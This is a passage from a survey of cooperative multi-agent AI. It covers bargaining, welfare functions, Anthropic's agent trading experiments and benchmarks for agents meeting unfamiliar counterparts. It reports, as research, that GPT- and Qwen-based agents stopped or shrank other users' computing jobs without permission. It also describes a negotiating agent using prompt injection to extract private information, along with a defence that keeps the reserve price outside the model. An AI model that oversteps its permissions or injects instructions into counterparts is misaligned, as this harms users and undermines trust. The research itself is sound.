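where u is the highest reward that any player can get in the game. This is about 11% of u if ε is 5%, and 2% if ε is 1%. But a smaller ε also makes the simulations longer. The chain is sure to end once two successive levels have both drawn the instruction to stop, which takes about 420 levels on average at 5% and about 10,000 at 1%. A practical version would need a way to store and reuse results, especially if each simulation meant running a large language model.

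Hammond and colleagues think AI systems might manage conditional disclosure more easily than people because of code, interpretability tools and cryptography. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that no current AI system can fully do it. One obstacle is that an agent must prove that the code it shows will actually govern its behaviour. Another is that the code may contain the secrets the agent wants to disclose only conditionally. They suggest keeping private facts in a separate module. Alternatively, both agents could send copies of themselves into a sealed environment, where the copies inspect each other and report only what both devices allow. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the environment deletes everything inside it.

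Neural networks pose a harder problem because their commitments, if they have any, are spread over billions of parameters. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained agents could understand each other's commitments unless their developers deliberately coordinated.

Cryptography solves only part of the problem. With *secure multi-party computation*, a buyer and a seller can calculate whether a trade is worthwhile, and at what price, without showing each other their values. This replaces the trusted broker, but it doesn't check whether the values they enter are true. If both sides can enter false numbers, Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit still applies. To get past it, the traders also need evidence for their numbers, such as a supplier's signed invoice that proves a seller's costs.

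Even a perfectly transparent agent can prove only what it knows. Suppose a seller would accept 40 for a bicycle but tells its agent never to go below 60. The agent can then prove that its limit is 60 by showing the buyer all its code and instructions. The seller is the one lying, so inspecting the agent's software won't expose the lie. Conditional disclosure therefore looks most promising for facts that leave records outside the agent, such as costs, stock levels and deadlines, and least promising for how much a principal wants something.

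### Agents that trade for people

Experiments have begun to show what happens when agents represent people with their own preferences. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had one language model act as the buyer and another as the seller of real consumer products. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had agents trade real people's belongings.

Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a budget of $100. Its model Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they would sell, what they would like to buy, and at what prices. Each person's agent then posted offers and negotiated on an internal messaging platform without consulting that person again. Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, all agents used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's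 smallest, instead. Participants later exchanged the goods from one of the Opus runs, in which the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |

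The differences in price are substantial relative to the median price of $12. Anthropic notes that they may be somewhat overstated, because Opus agents may also have been better at finding good opportunities.

The owners hardly noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku. They rated the fairness of individual deals at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A principal therefore can't count on feeling cheated when its agent negotiates badly.

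Instructions to bargain aggressively made no clear difference. Sellers who gave them received about $6 more per item, but they had also told their agents to ask for about $26 more, and the advantage was no longer significant after Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices. Those prices could reflect bluffing or better goods. Anthropic knew what people had told their agents but not what the goods were worth to them, so nobody can calculate how close this market came to the best possible result. The participants were also colleagues who volunteered, and the market was not especially competitive.

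Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) used conversations to learn people's preferences. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. Participants also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared each ranking with the agent's prediction of it. The agents ordered 61% of pairs correctly, or about 27 of the 45 possible pairs, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing.

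Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. An agent in the earlier Project Deal had the same problem when it bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. The people in both cases had every reason to be honest with their own agents, so interviewing an agent's principal for longer may be an easier first improvement than working out what a counterpart is hiding.

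Counterparts may also try to extract private information without any agreement. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a *Financial Times* story, describes more than 180,000 negotiations that Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran between AI agents, over matters such as job and rental contracts. In one of them, an agent used *prompt injection* (hiding instructions in a message) to try to get the other to reveal private information. In the earlier example, a buyer who learned that the seller would accept 0.4 could offer just above that instead of paying 0.567.

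According to the same report, Anthropic has explored having users sign a document stating their agent's task and the rules it must follow. If counterparts could check this document, they would know what the agent may do, though not what its principal really wants. The document should not include the principal's lowest acceptable price. A builder can also keep that price from the negotiating model by storing it in separate code that blocks any deal below it, so that a successful prompt injection cannot extract it from the model.

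## Deciding whose rewards to prioritise

An agent can learn from honest reports what everyone wants, but the reports don't settle what it should do when people want different things. A buyer and a seller who have proved to each other how much they value an item still have to divide the gain from trading it, and each wants the larger share. Any division gives some rewards more weight than others, even if nobody states the weights.

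### Who is deciding

How much weight other agents' rewards deserve depends on who makes the decision. In *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019) distinguish between agents that serve one shared interest, agents that each follow their own agenda, and an outside party that wants a good result for everyone. In their example, friends leave the choice of a holiday to software, with one agent per friend. They will all get the same prices, beach and museums, but they value them differently. Each agent can argue for its own friend, whereas an outside party might look for the fairest choice.

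An agent that acts for one principal may put that principal first. A car buyer's agent has no duty to raise the seller's reward, and needs to know what the seller values mainly because the seller can refuse a bad offer. The law and ordinary honesty still limit what the agent may do. A principal who cares about the other side can tell the agent to give that side's reward some weight, which amounts to choosing the agent's social value orientation.

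An agent that serves several principals has no such default. If two colleagues share an assistant and it favours one of them, it needs a reason the other could accept, such as a deadline or a rule they agreed on beforehand.

The designer of a shared environment, such as a marketplace or a system of traffic lights, usually can't choose the agents' actions but can set the rules and charges they face. A designer may also consider the welfare of people outside the interaction. Rădulescu and colleagues suggest that the welfare of a traffic system could include pollution as well as how fairly waiting time is divided among vehicles.

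Giving everyone a loyal agent does not solve the designer's problem. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents that faithfully serve their own principals can still conflict if the principals' interests diverge.

### Four fair rules for one game

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) use a small game in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* to show how reasonable people can disagree about priorities. Two agents each choose B or S, and they earn something only if their choices match. Agent 1's reward comes first.

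| | Agent 2 chooses B | Agent 2 chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1 chooses S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both matching outcomes are Pareto-optimal equilibria, but agent 1 prefers B and agent 2 prefers S. A game is a *bargaining problem* when it has several Pareto-optimal equilibria and the agents prefer different ones.

A *welfare function* combines the agents' rewards into one number, so that a decider can rank the outcomes. The four best-known ones work as follows:

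- The utilitarian function adds the rewards. The total is 5 for B and 4 for S, so B is better.
- The egalitarian function looks only at the agent who gets least. This agent gets 1 under B and 2 under S, so S is better.
- The Nash function multiplies the agents' gains over what they would get if they failed to agree, which is 0 here. Suppose they toss a coin that both can see and choose B with probability p. The product is (2 + 2p) × (2 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2. The agents then average 3 and 1.5, for a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either outcome alone.
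- The Kalai–Smorodinsky function gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could hope for. A fair coin does this too, because 3 is 75% of 4 and 1.5 is 75% of 2.

Now multiply all of agent 2's rewards by 3, so that B gives (4, 3) and S gives (2, 6).

| Welfare function | Choice in the original game | Choice after multiplying agent 2's rewards by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | B | S |
| Egalitarian | S | B 80% of the time, so that each averages 3.6 |
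| Nash | Fair coin | Fair coin |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Fair coin | Fair coin |

The utilitarian choice has changed from B to S, and the egalitarian choice has moved most of the way from S to B. Yet agent 2 would behave exactly as before, so an observer can't tell from behaviour which version of the game is correct. Anyone who uses the sum or the minimum has to decide how many units of agent 2's reward one unit of agent 1's is worth, and justify this with something other than the agents' choices.

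The Nash function avoids that comparison, but it favours an agent with a good fallback. If agent 1 could earn 1 elsewhere when the talks fail, the best coin would come up B 75% of the time. Agent 1 therefore has a reason to improve its fallback, or to exaggerate it. Under the sum, one agent can lose because another's prospects improve. Suppose B gave agent 1 only 2.5 at first. The total for B would be 3.5, so the agents would choose S. If agent 1's reward for B then rose to 4, they would switch to B, and agent 2's reward would drop from 2 to 1.

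Welfare functions can at least rule out some demands. Stastny and colleagues describe a game with possible outcomes (15, 10) and (1, 11), and argue that no impartial welfare function would rank the second higher. This is convincing if the rewards are on a common scale. But if one unit of agent 2's reward were worth more than 14 units of agent 1's, the second outcome would have the higher total.

### Putting rewards on a common scale

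One response is to rescale everyone's rewards in the same way before adding them. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes each stakeholder's preferences as a list of weights on different criteria, rescales each list so that the squares of its weights add up to 1, and averages the lists. It notes that the weights themselves could be made to add up to 1 instead.

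The choice between these methods can change which policy is selected. Suppose one stakeholder cares only about urgency and another cares equally about urgency and expected survival. The first method gives average weights of 0.85 for urgency and 0.35 for survival, while the second gives 0.75 and 0.25. If one policy improves urgency by 1 unit and another improves survival by 2.7 units, the survival policy scores higher under the first method (0.95 to 0.85) and the urgency policy scores higher under the second (0.75 to 0.68). Both methods treat the stakeholders alike, so fairness between them doesn't determine which method to use.

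*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) avoids the problem by using only the order in which agents rank policies. Since there are infinitely many policies, a policy's rank for an agent is the share of all policies that the agent likes less. A designer can then apply voting rules to these ranks. *Quantile fairness*, which makes the lowest rank that any agent gives the chosen policy as high as possible, looked fairest in the experiments.

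In the game above, a coin that comes up B with probability p has rank p for agent 1 and 1 − p for agent 2, so quantile fairness again selects a fair coin. The result does not depend on the scale of anyone's rewards, but it depends on how the designer lists the options. If the list contains two versions of B that differ only in name, more of the possible policies choose B more than half the time, and the selected coin comes up B 71% of the time. Ranks also do not reflect how much is at stake, so an agent whose principal could lose a home gets no more weight than one whose principal could lose a minute.

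### Harsanyi's theorem

A theorem by John Harsanyi, who later introduced types, is the usual argument for adding rewards. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes how researchers apply it to an AI system with several principals. The theorem assumes that:

- each principal ranks gambles by their expected reward, and so does the system;
- everyone agrees on the probabilities;
- the system is indifferent between two gambles whenever all the principals are, and prefers one gamble whenever they all do.

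The system's own reward function must then be a weighted sum of the principals' reward functions:

U(x) = w₁ × u₁(x) + w₂ × u₂(x) + … + wₙ × uₙ(x)

apart from a constant that affects no decision. The reason is that the system's judgement of a gamble can depend only on what each principal expects from it. A fair coin between two options gives every principal the midpoint of its two expected rewards, and it has to give the system the midpoint too. Only a weighted sum has this property for all options.

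The theorem does not determine the weights. This is the problem of scale again, since multiplying a principal's rewards by 3 and dividing its weight by 3 gives the same U. In the game above, B is better if w₂ is less than twice w₁, and S is better if w₂ is more than twice w₁. Harsanyi (1955) argues in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* that whether the weights have an objective basis or rest on value judgements depends on how much is known about the people concerned. A builder would therefore collect facts about how each outcome affects people, such as hours lost or injuries risked, and then state openly how much each fact counts.

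The theorem also conflicts with strictly preferring a fair coin toss to both of the outcomes it decides between. Under a weighted sum, the toss is never better than both, so a system with that preference violates one of the theorem's assumptions. Some people take this as an argument against the Nash function. Others think tossing a coin is fairer than handing something indivisible to one of two people with equal claims to it, and conclude that the assumptions are too strong. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that other rules may often work better in practice, even for someone who accepts the weighted sum as an ideal.

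### When fair rules clash

Two companies that train their agents separately may choose different welfare functions, each for good reasons. If agent 1 maximises the sum of rewards and always chooses B, while agent 2 maximises the minimum reward and always chooses S, both earn 0 forever. Stastny and colleagues call this *normative disagreement*. It doesn't arise in the prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious cooperative outcome. It also needn't arise in a symmetric version of the game above, with outcomes (3, 2) and (2, 3), because every impartial welfare function allows the agents to pick between them with a fair coin.

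Stastny and colleagues tested this with agents that had trained separately. In one of their training methods, each agent learns a policy that maximises a given welfare function and another that punishes the other player. It switches to punishment when the other player seems to be cheating. Pairs of these agents generally cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, but they did much worse in bargaining problems when they had learned different welfare functions.

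The most detailed results come from a game in which two players move around a grid and collect coins. Some coins require both players to arrive together, and others are for one player alone. The players' total reward is highest if they collect only the joint coins, but this benefits one player more than the other. An *inequity-averse* welfare function subtracts a penalty for unequal rewards from the total, so it is highest when the player who benefits less also takes some coins alone. In the table, 0 means cooperation failed, and 1 means the result was ideal under total reward, the inequity-averse function, or both.

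| Functions the first player accepts | Second player accepts only the sum | Second player accepts only the inequity-averse function | Second player accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Only the inequity-averse function | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Two fair-minded agents can do very badly together, as the score of 0.12 shows. The second player took coins that it considered its fair share, and the first player punished this as cheating. When the players swapped functions, they scored 0.92, probably because each player's function then favoured the other player, so neither claimed anything that the other would have refused. Different ideas of fairness seem to do the most damage when each agent's idea happens to favour that agent.

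### Flexible agents and stubborn ones

The last row and column of the table show Stastny and colleagues' remedy, a *norm-adaptive* agent that accepts several welfare functions. When its counterpart does something unexpected, the agent checks whether the behaviour fits another function on its list. If it does, the agent picks again at random from the list. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the functions. Making the first player adaptive raised the score of 0.12 to 0.91, and making only the second player adaptive raised it to 0.69. In the game with B and S, the agents failed to coordinate only if their lists had no function in common.

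A stubborn counterpart can exploit a flexible agent. If agent 2 accepts both functions and agent 1 accepts only the sum, they will end up at B every time. The table shows what the agents earn per round once they have settled, assuming two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on either outcome.

| | Agent 2 insists on S | Agent 2 is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 insists on B | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
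| Agent 1 is flexible | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

This has the same structure as the junction. Each agent does best to insist if the other is flexible, and to be flexible if the other insists. Norm-adaptive agents may still be an improvement because they make it possible to recover from a clash, but their builders now face a bargaining problem over how flexible to make them.

Stastny and colleagues also prove a limit on agents that refuse to be exploited. If each agent follows its part of an equilibrium, but the two equilibria differ, each gets at most the lower of its rewards in the two. In this example, that is 2 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2. If agent 1 could get more than 2 by insisting on B while agent 2 followed S, it would gain by abandoning S, so S would not be an equilibrium. To exceed this limit, at least one agent has to accept some risk of exploitation.

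These experiments assume that the agents know each other's rewards. If rewards are hidden and agent 2 insists on S, agent 1 can't tell whether agent 2 is egalitarian or selfish, since a selfish agent 2 would also want S. To find out, agent 1 would have to see agent 2 play a game where the egalitarian choice goes against agent 2's own interest.

### Agreements that leave nobody worse off

An agent that expects to get its way will see any compromise as a loss, so two optimistic agents may find no compromise that both accept. *Safe Pareto improvements* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) can avoid this problem. They are agreements that leave every agent at least as well off as it would have been in the original game, however the agents would have played it. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) builds them from *token games*. The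 agents first bind themselves to a table that turns symbolic moves into real actions and payments. They then each write down a symbolic move, reveal the moves at the same time, and carry out the corresponding actions and payments.

Their conditions allow such an agreement in the game with B and S, if rewards are like money and the agents can pay each other:

| Symbolic moves | Original rewards | New rewards | What the agents really do |
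|---|---|---|---|
| Both write B | 4, 1 | 4, 1 | Both choose B |
| Both write S | 2, 2 | 3, 2 | Both choose B, and agent 1 pays agent 2 1 |
| They write different letters | 0, 0 | 2, 0 on average | With probability 0.4, both choose B and agent 2 pays agent 1 1; otherwise they mismatch |

Agent 1's new reward is always half its old reward plus 2, and agent 2's reward stays the same. This only changes the scale of agent 1's reward, so each agent has the same reasons to insist or give way as before. Agent 2 loses nothing and agent 1 usually gains, whatever they would have done in the original game.

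The agreement keeps some mismatches because, if a mismatch gave agent 1 much more than 2, agent 1 would have less reason to avoid one and might insist on B more often, which could hurt agent 2. Similarly, in Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, a version of chicken in which both sides gain, the agreement reduces each side's loss from a clash from 9 to 2, but to do this it has to let a real clash happen in 5 out of 12 cases in which both sides dare.

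The method needs several conditions:

- The agents must be able to make binding joint commitments before they play.
- They must play the new game as they would have played the old one. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states this as a formal assumption about games that are identical except for labels and scale. It may fail for language models, some of which favour an action just because of its label.
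- Agreements with payments need a currency that both sides value in proportion to their rewards, and enough of it.
- The original game must leave room for improvement. At the junction, payments between the drivers don't help, because the outcomes in which one driver goes and the other waits already have the highest possible total.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest bringing in an outsider when the agents can't create a gain by themselves. At the junction, the drivers could agree that one car will always go and the other will wait, whatever they write down. If both write "go", they pay the outsider 23 between them, so that each ends up at −10, as in a crash. If both write "wait", they pay 3. An outsider who expects each driver to write "go" with probability 3/13 would value this promise at 3. The drivers could sell it for 3, keep 1.5 each and avoid a crash. They must not make other commitments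 before the sale, because committing to drive recklessly could raise the price.

In tests on 50,000 random games of each size, agreements with payments were possible far more often than earlier kinds of agreement, and they produced larger gains. But several agreements are often possible, and the agents may disagree about which to adopt. Payments tended to make this choice harder because they let the agents shift gains from one to the other. If the agents fail to agree, they are left with the original game.

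Programs could delay choosing whose rewards to prioritise until they have to. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes *renegotiation*, in which programs first compute what they would do by default, and move to a better outcome only if the default is inefficient. Similarly, *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) shows that a designer who decides which game others will play can sometimes know that one game is better for all of them without predicting which equilibrium they will reach.

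### Principals who exaggerate

An agent with several principals can choose a welfare function itself, so no other agent will contradict its choice. But it still has to find out what its principals want, and they may mislead it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) models this as a game in which a robot tries to help several people without knowing their rewards. The people first show the robot what they like through their own actions, and the robot then tries to maximise their total reward.

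Suppose two housemates show a robot how to divide its time between the kitchen and the garden, and it copies the average. One wants 60% of the time spent on the kitchen and the other wants 20%. If both are honest, the robot spends 40% on the kitchen. The first housemate can get exactly 60% by showing the robot 100%. In general, a person among N can work out what to show from

N × (what the person wants) − (the sum of what the others show)

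as long as the result is something the person can actually demonstrate. In a follow-up paper, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms*, show that a computer can find the best misleading demonstration quickly for a common type of learning algorithm. Difficulty therefore offers no protection.

Rules other than averaging can also reward exaggeration. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, every rule for choosing one of at least three possible outcomes either lets a single person decide or sometimes rewards a false report, provided people may rank the outcomes in any order. Alan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved this independently in the 1970s, after William Vickrey had suspected something similar in 1960 (*Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions*, 2011). Gibbard's later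 version covers rules that involve chance. Fickinger and colleagues show that the theorem also applies to demonstrations if people care little about the demonstration itself compared with what the robot does afterwards.

A builder can avoid the theorem by giving up one of its assumptions. If people can pay, an auction may make honesty worthwhile. If each person wants the result as close as possible to a favourite point, the robot can use the median instead of the average. If a third housemate wants 40%, the median is 40%, and the housemate who wants 60% gains nothing by asking for 100%.

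Fickinger and colleagues propose a third way, learning from actions that have real consequences for the person. Someone who does pointless work in the kitchen just to influence the robot wastes their own time. In a vote with three people and three options, the share of preferences that gave a person a reason to vote tactically fell from 1/3 to 1/9 when the direct consequences mattered as much as the result of the vote. Removing the incentive completely may require the consequences to matter much more. In one of their simulations, people became honest only when they gave their own demonstrations about 100 times as much weight as the robot's behaviour. A household robot will probably act far more often than its owners demonstrate, so this method may be too weak on its own.

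Honest demonstrations can also hide the best compromise. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The second option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would demonstrate it, so the robot also has to ask about second choices.

### One shared agent or one each

Users who share a resource can either give the problem to one agent or each send their own. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared these arrangements in 77 scenarios, using up to five models in each of four simulated settings:

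- researchers who share a budget for computing jobs;
- programmers who want their changes merged before a deadline;
- urgent patients who need appointments at a fully booked clinic;
- people who arrange a group meal or trip.

Each user had a separate goal, and resources were too scarce to satisfy everyone. In one arrangement, a single coordinator served all the users. In another, each user had an agent, and the agents could exchange messages. The table shows average results for two models. For the first two settings, it gives the value achieved as a share of the best possible. For the clinic, it gives how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

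| Setting | Opus 5, one shared agent | Opus 5, one each | Sonnet 5, one shared agent | Sonnet 5, one each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging changes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the shared agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. Teams that could not exchange messages did even worse with the computing budget, at 7% for Opus 5 and 2% for Sonnet 5. But at the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, teams without messaging did at least as well as teams with it for most models.

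Most of these failures look more like poor organisation than hard bargaining. With the computing budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the group orders, someone nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but it arrived before the order was placed in only 47–67% of cases.

Better procedures closed much of the gap between the teams and the shared agent. Teams of four or eight with a leader that ranked jobs by value used the computing budget better than the shared agent did. At the clinic, three extra instructions raised the teams' success rate to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, higher than the shared agent achieved without those instructions. In the group orders, Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages.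 With the check, 73% of Opus 5's failed attempts succeeded when rerun, compared with 46% without it. The results are therefore good evidence against uncoordinated teams but weaker evidence for using a single agent.

These scores also leave out some reasons to avoid a single shared agent. Paliskara and colleagues assigned values to the jobs, so they decided in advance how much each user's reward counted. Real users may dispute such values, and the total can be high even when one of them loses out. In the computing setting, agents based on GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, and the total was usually higher when they did.

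The simulated users had no opportunity to exaggerate either. Real users of a shared agent would soon learn that urgent-sounding requests come first. They would also have to trust one agent with all their private information, and an error or a successful attack on it would affect all of them. A buyer and a seller have particular reason to refuse to share an agent, because one that knows both their limits can decide who gets the whole gain from the trade.

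A shared agent makes most sense within one organisation, where someone has the authority to set priorities and users can appeal against them. Strangers would usually do better to keep their own agents and agree on a few procedures, such as requiring every agent to read its messages before placing an order. They can do this without first agreeing on whose reward matters more.

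## Testing an agent against counterparts it has not met

An agent may do well only because it has learned the habits of the counterparts it trained with. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers still test AI systems in isolation, although these systems will soon have to deal with one another. A test for an agent that will meet strangers could go as follows:

1. Before training, set aside counterparts that differ in reward, skill and honesty, and never let the agent train with them.
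2. During the test, ask the agent before each move how likely each of the counterpart's possible actions is.
3. Record what everyone does and what rewards they get.
4. Score the agent's predictions, its choices and the outcome for the group separately.
5. Repeat the test with small changes that help to locate the cause of a failure.

### Choosing the counterparts

The counterparts should differ enough that the agent has to tell them apart. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) suggest checking this by drawing two counterparts at random, finding the best response to the first, and calculating how much an agent would give up by using it against the second. In rock-paper-scissors, if each opponent always repeats one move, a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the agent gives up an average of 1 per round, so adapting matters a great deal. At the unmarked junction, a test with only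 hurried and competitive drivers would score 0, because waiting is the best response to both.

The tester can create counterparts with different rewards by training them on different reward functions. The tester can also vary their skill by changing the reliability parameter β, and their honesty by changing how often they misstate their priorities. It is best to include every combination of these properties, so three reward functions, two levels of skill and two levels of honesty would give twelve kinds of counterpart. If all the skilled counterparts lied and all the clumsy ones told the truth, an agent could pass by treating clumsiness as a sign of honesty.

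The tester should also keep whole kinds of counterpart out of training. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes bots that cooperate until another player has defected against them a certain number of times, then retaliate forever. An agent that has trained with bots that retaliate after one or three defections will probably cope with one that retaliates after two. The test is much harder if the agent has never trained with a bot that retaliates.

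### Measuring predictions

A good measure of prediction is *log loss*, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the agent gave to the action the counterpart then took. Lower values mean better predictions.

| Predicted chance of yielding | Log loss |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.76 |
| 70% | 0.61 |
| 60% | 0.63 |
| 50% | 0.69 |

If the tester only counts correct guesses, predicting a 90% chance that the other driver yields is as accurate as predicting 60%, because both make yielding the more likely action. But the 90% prediction is overconfident and has a worse log loss than predicting 50%. It would also lead to a worse choice at the junction, where an agent should go only if the other driver yields more than 77% of the time. An agent that predicts 90% will go and lose 0.9 on average, while one that predicts 60% will wait and lose nothing.

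An agent is *calibrated* if events to which it gives a probability of 90% happen about 90% of the time. Checking calibration helps find overconfidence, but it doesn't show whether the agent can tell its counterparts apart. If 70% of the drivers in a test always yield and the rest never do, an agent that gives every driver a 70% chance of yielding is perfectly calibrated. Its log loss is 0.61, compared with nearly 0 for an agent that recognises each driver.

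### Measuring choices

A tester can measure the quality of a choice by its *regret*, here the difference between what the agent earned and what an ideal agent that knew the counterpart's true rewards would have earned. Some regret is unavoidable. At the junction where one driver in five is hurried, an agent that doesn't know the driver's type is right to go, but its regret still averages 2.0. The tester should therefore also calculate what a perfect planner would have earned using the agent's own predictions. Any shortfall from that amount is due to the agent's choices.

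Riemer and colleagues tested several open language models in 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always repeated one move. An older model, LLAMA-2 70B, predicted the opponent's move correctly 96.8% of the time, but its regret was 0.971 per round, about the same as from playing at random. If it had acted on its predictions, its regret would have been 0.048, so about 95% of the regret came from not using them.

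Newer models can have similar trouble. *DialToM* (2026) cites two recent benchmarks, RecToM and SimpleToM, in which frontier models could infer mental states but failed to apply what they inferred. Conversely, Xie and colleagues' model played hide-and-seek better after training but still made poor forecasts.

Average reward can be misleading when some counterparts make better partners than others. Suppose the best possible result is 10 with partner A and 2 with partner B. One agent earns 8 with A and 0.5 with B, while another earns 6 and 2. The first agent has the higher average reward, 4.25 against 4, but it achieves an average of 53% of the best possible result with each partner, compared with 80% for the second. *ZSC-Eval* (2023) therefore recommends comparing an agent with an approximate best response to each partner.

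### Measuring the outcome for the group

Freihaut and Ramponi's Nash gap measures the most that any agent could gain by changing only its own policy, but not whether the outcome is good. The table reports this gap for two ordinary drivers at the junction, along with their total reward and the average reward of whichever driver gets less.

| What the drivers do | Nash gap | Total reward | Worst-off driver |
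|---|---|---|---|
| One always goes and the other always waits | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| A coin that both can see decides who goes | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Each goes with probability 3/13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both always wait | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Both always go | 10 | −20 | −10 |

The first three arrangements are all stable, but the third wastes everything the drivers could have gained. The first and second have the same total reward, although the second is fairer. Measuring an arrangement by total reward or by the worst-off driver's reward assumes that the drivers' rewards are on a common scale.

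To measure exploitability, the tester can freeze the agent's policy and train a new counterpart against it. The result is a lower bound, since a better-trained counterpart might exploit the agent more. If the agent's and counterpart's interests partly align, the tester can usefully train one counterpart to maximise its own reward and another to minimise the agent's, because extortion and sabotage may exploit different weaknesses.

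### Melting Pot

The best-known early benchmark of this kind is Melting Pot, which Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. It has more than 80 test scenarios in 21 simple game worlds. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that agents may train in each world without limit but never meet the test bots during training, so the test isolates their ability to deal with unfamiliar counterparts.

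Leibo and colleagues created the bots by rewarding them for particular events and combining the resulting behaviours with simple code. One bot, for example, cleans a shared river only if others are cleaning it. In *visitor mode*, the bots are the majority, and the tested agents have to notice and follow their conventions. In *resident mode*, the tested agents are the majority and have to cope with a few unfamiliar bots. A third kind of scenario has no bots, only copies of a single agent, which would reveal the problem of identical cars that all go at once.

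Leibo and colleagues compared agents trained to maximise their own reward with *prosocial* agents trained to maximise the group's. In the stag hunt, two types of prosocial agent did about as well in training as their selfish versions, but scored closer to random play in the test. All they had learned was to cooperate with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. But only prosocial agents learned to keep the river reasonably clean, and the bots usually earned more when playing with them. Which agents did better therefore depends partly on whose reward the tester counts.

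A 2023 contest scored only the tested agents' rewards, so harm to the bots they played with didn't count against them. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report in *Melting Pot Contest* that 8 of 23 teams beat the best earlier method on 51 held-out scenarios, but that the bots often did badly alongside the top teams' agents. In one recording, two agents from the same team killed the only bot present and shared its territory.

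The winning entry consisted of handwritten rules. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, its agents began one of the games with a fixed sequence of actions and treated neighbours as strangers if they did not do the same. This let the agents recognise their own copies without learning anything about the strangers' reward functions.

### The Concordia contest

The organisers' next contest, in 2024, used conversations between language models instead of game worlds. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. The 25 teams built their agents by writing code around the same small model, Gemma 2 9B. The agents had to haggle over fruit, agree on a pub, decide whether to strike, negotiate an alliance between villages, and play games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

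The agents scored an average of 0.426 on 14 held-out scenarios, where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest scores theoretically possible in a scenario. Only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline called the "rational agent". Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Because all the agents used the same small 2024 model, these results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

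The five highest-ranked agents and the baseline then played one another. The table shows their Elo ratings, which are calculated separately for each round, so only differences within a column are meaningful.

| Place in the first round | Elo in the first round | Elo among the finalists |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1588 | 1433 |
| 2nd | 1577 | 1538 |
| 3rd | 1566 | 1476 |
| 4th | 1564 | 1561 |
| 5th | 1562 | 1533 |
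| 16th (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 |

The agent that did best against the organisers' bots came last among the finalists, behind the baseline. This suggests that success with one set of strangers may not carry over to another, but two other results weaken this evidence. On the usual Elo scale, the first-placed agent's lead over the fifth in the first round means that it would do better than that agent only about 54% of the time. Three other ranking methods put it fourth among the finalists, ahead of the baseline, and all four methods gave the same top three.

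### Reconstructing an opponent's program

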